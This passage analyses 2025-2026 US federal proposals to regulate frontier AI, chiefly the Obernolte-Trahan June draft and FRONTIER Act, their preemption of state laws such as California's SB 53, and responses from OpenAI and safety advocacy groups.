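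In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override the state laws by statute, which the president could not do.

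### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Its provisions on frontier models borrowed heavily from California, New York and Illinois, and used the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents as SB 53. The wide-ranging draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

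The draft would have forbidden states to establish, keep in effect or enforce any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize", separately from those it would preempt. The difference is slight for a developer, because California could no longer have enforced SB 53 but its attorney general could have sued under a similar federal statute.

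The line between developing a model and deploying it is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a law that covers chatbots offered to the public but requires changes to how a model is trained or tested before release. Courts would have had to decide whether such a law regulated development or deployment.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to a release carried by Capitol Releases, they spent seven weeks collecting feedback and narrowed the preemption in response. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, including Scott Peters, who joined the House members asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024 and two years later backed this federal alternative.

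The bill is stronger than SB 53 on most of the duties they share. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to meet federal minimum requirements for their safety frameworks and undergo an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so filing one incident report 30 days late could lead to a $30 million penalty. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

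The bill would also close the gap left by the late changes to SB 53, because any theft of model weights would be reportable, even if no one was hurt. It should easily satisfy the two tests in California's equivalence clause if its deadlines are short enough, but the summary does not specify the deadlines.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. This limit looks like a response to the sudden action against Anthropic in June 2026, though officials could presumably still use export controls by giving a different reason.

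Section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" makes the section's effect on existing laws uncertain. A California lawyer could argue that SB 53 is not new because it was already in force, but the sponsors say in their summary that the clause is aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, which would weaken that argument.

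The three areas also leave states room that the June draft did not. Going by the summary, a state might still be able to enact SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on unreasonably risky releases, because neither is a transparency, auditing or incident reporting rule. The same would hold for the emergency shutdown power that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November, but the agency's proposal for independent testing would probably be barred. Blocking the states' mildest rules while leaving them free to pass the harshest would be odd, and a court might well read the clause more broadly to avoid that result.

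### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was then still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also needed consideration by the Science Committee, where Lofgren is the senior Democrat. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, but not yet the full text. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, as the bills on the AI Safety Institute did two years earlier.

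Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on a separate Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care and a power to stop releases were the core of SB 1047, so in exchange for preemption, senators were considering something close to the bill that members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework on catastrophic risks.

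### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI no longer argues that states should stay out of AI regulation. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which it published in June 2026, proposes a national framework based on the state laws, a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models, and a wider plan to protect society from AI's dangers. OpenAI calls the first proposal "reverse federalism", meaning that states agree on common rules and Congress then adopts them.

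In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published that July, Lehane (2026) proposed a division of work between the states and the federal government. He argued that states should copy one another's requirements for published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. They should leave the management of major national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have the resources and the access to classified systems. He also warned that differing state laws would divert money from safety, especially at start-ups.

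The point about testing is sound, for much the same reasons as in 2024. The point about start-ups is weaker, at least for frontier safety laws, because few start-ups can afford a training run large enough for those laws to apply.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a line-by-line critique, summarises the blueprint's first step as codifying the state laws and then preempting the states. In his July article, by contrast, Lehane expected state laws to differ somewhat and did not explicitly ask Congress to preempt them. The critique's other main objection is that the federal evaluator OpenAI proposes could not block a deployment. A developer could therefore read a bad result and release the model anyway, which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's hope that testing will prevent harm.

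### The dispute over preemption

Safety groups object less to a national rule than to a weak one that restricts what states can do. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a federal law should require companies to have reasonable safeguards and to withhold models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, as the RAISE Act did when New York's legislature first passed it. It also calls for letting federal agencies set safety standards and hold companies to them, not only to the companies' own plans.

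Still, copying SB 53 into federal law would not necessarily be bad. Most of the argument depends on whether Congress would let states add stricter rules. If it did, the federal law would extend the same duties to developers nationwide and leave California free to go further. Otherwise, the whole country would be held to a compromise that the technology industry had already helped to weaken.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill partly addressed such criticism through its minimum requirements and emergency orders. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) considered the July bill an improvement but called for major changes. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supported the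 bill.

Obernolte and Trahan defend a single national rule because AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they also argued that the framework must survive changes of administration, which Biden's order did not. Neither point shows that federal law must preempt state law, because a federal statute would apply nationwide and outlast a president even if California kept its own.

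Their better argument is about uniformity and enforcement. One standard would spare developers from comparing several, and both versions of the bill would let state attorneys general sue to enforce it, so the federal government would not be what Trahan's office called "a single point of failure". The office compared this to the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. The Clean Air Act is a poor comparison because it lets California set stricter rules for cars, while the bill's preemption clause would deny the state similar room on AI.

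Shared enforcement would also give states limited power, because state attorneys general could sue over the federal rules but not write them. The July bill leaves the minimum requirements for safety frameworks to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, who could also raise the thresholds for coverage but, going by the summary, not lower them. An administration that disliked the law could write weak requirements and raise the thresholds so that fewer companies were covered, and California would have no rules of its own to fall back on. The June draft at least set an expiry date for its preemption, which the sponsors said would force Congress to keep paying attention.
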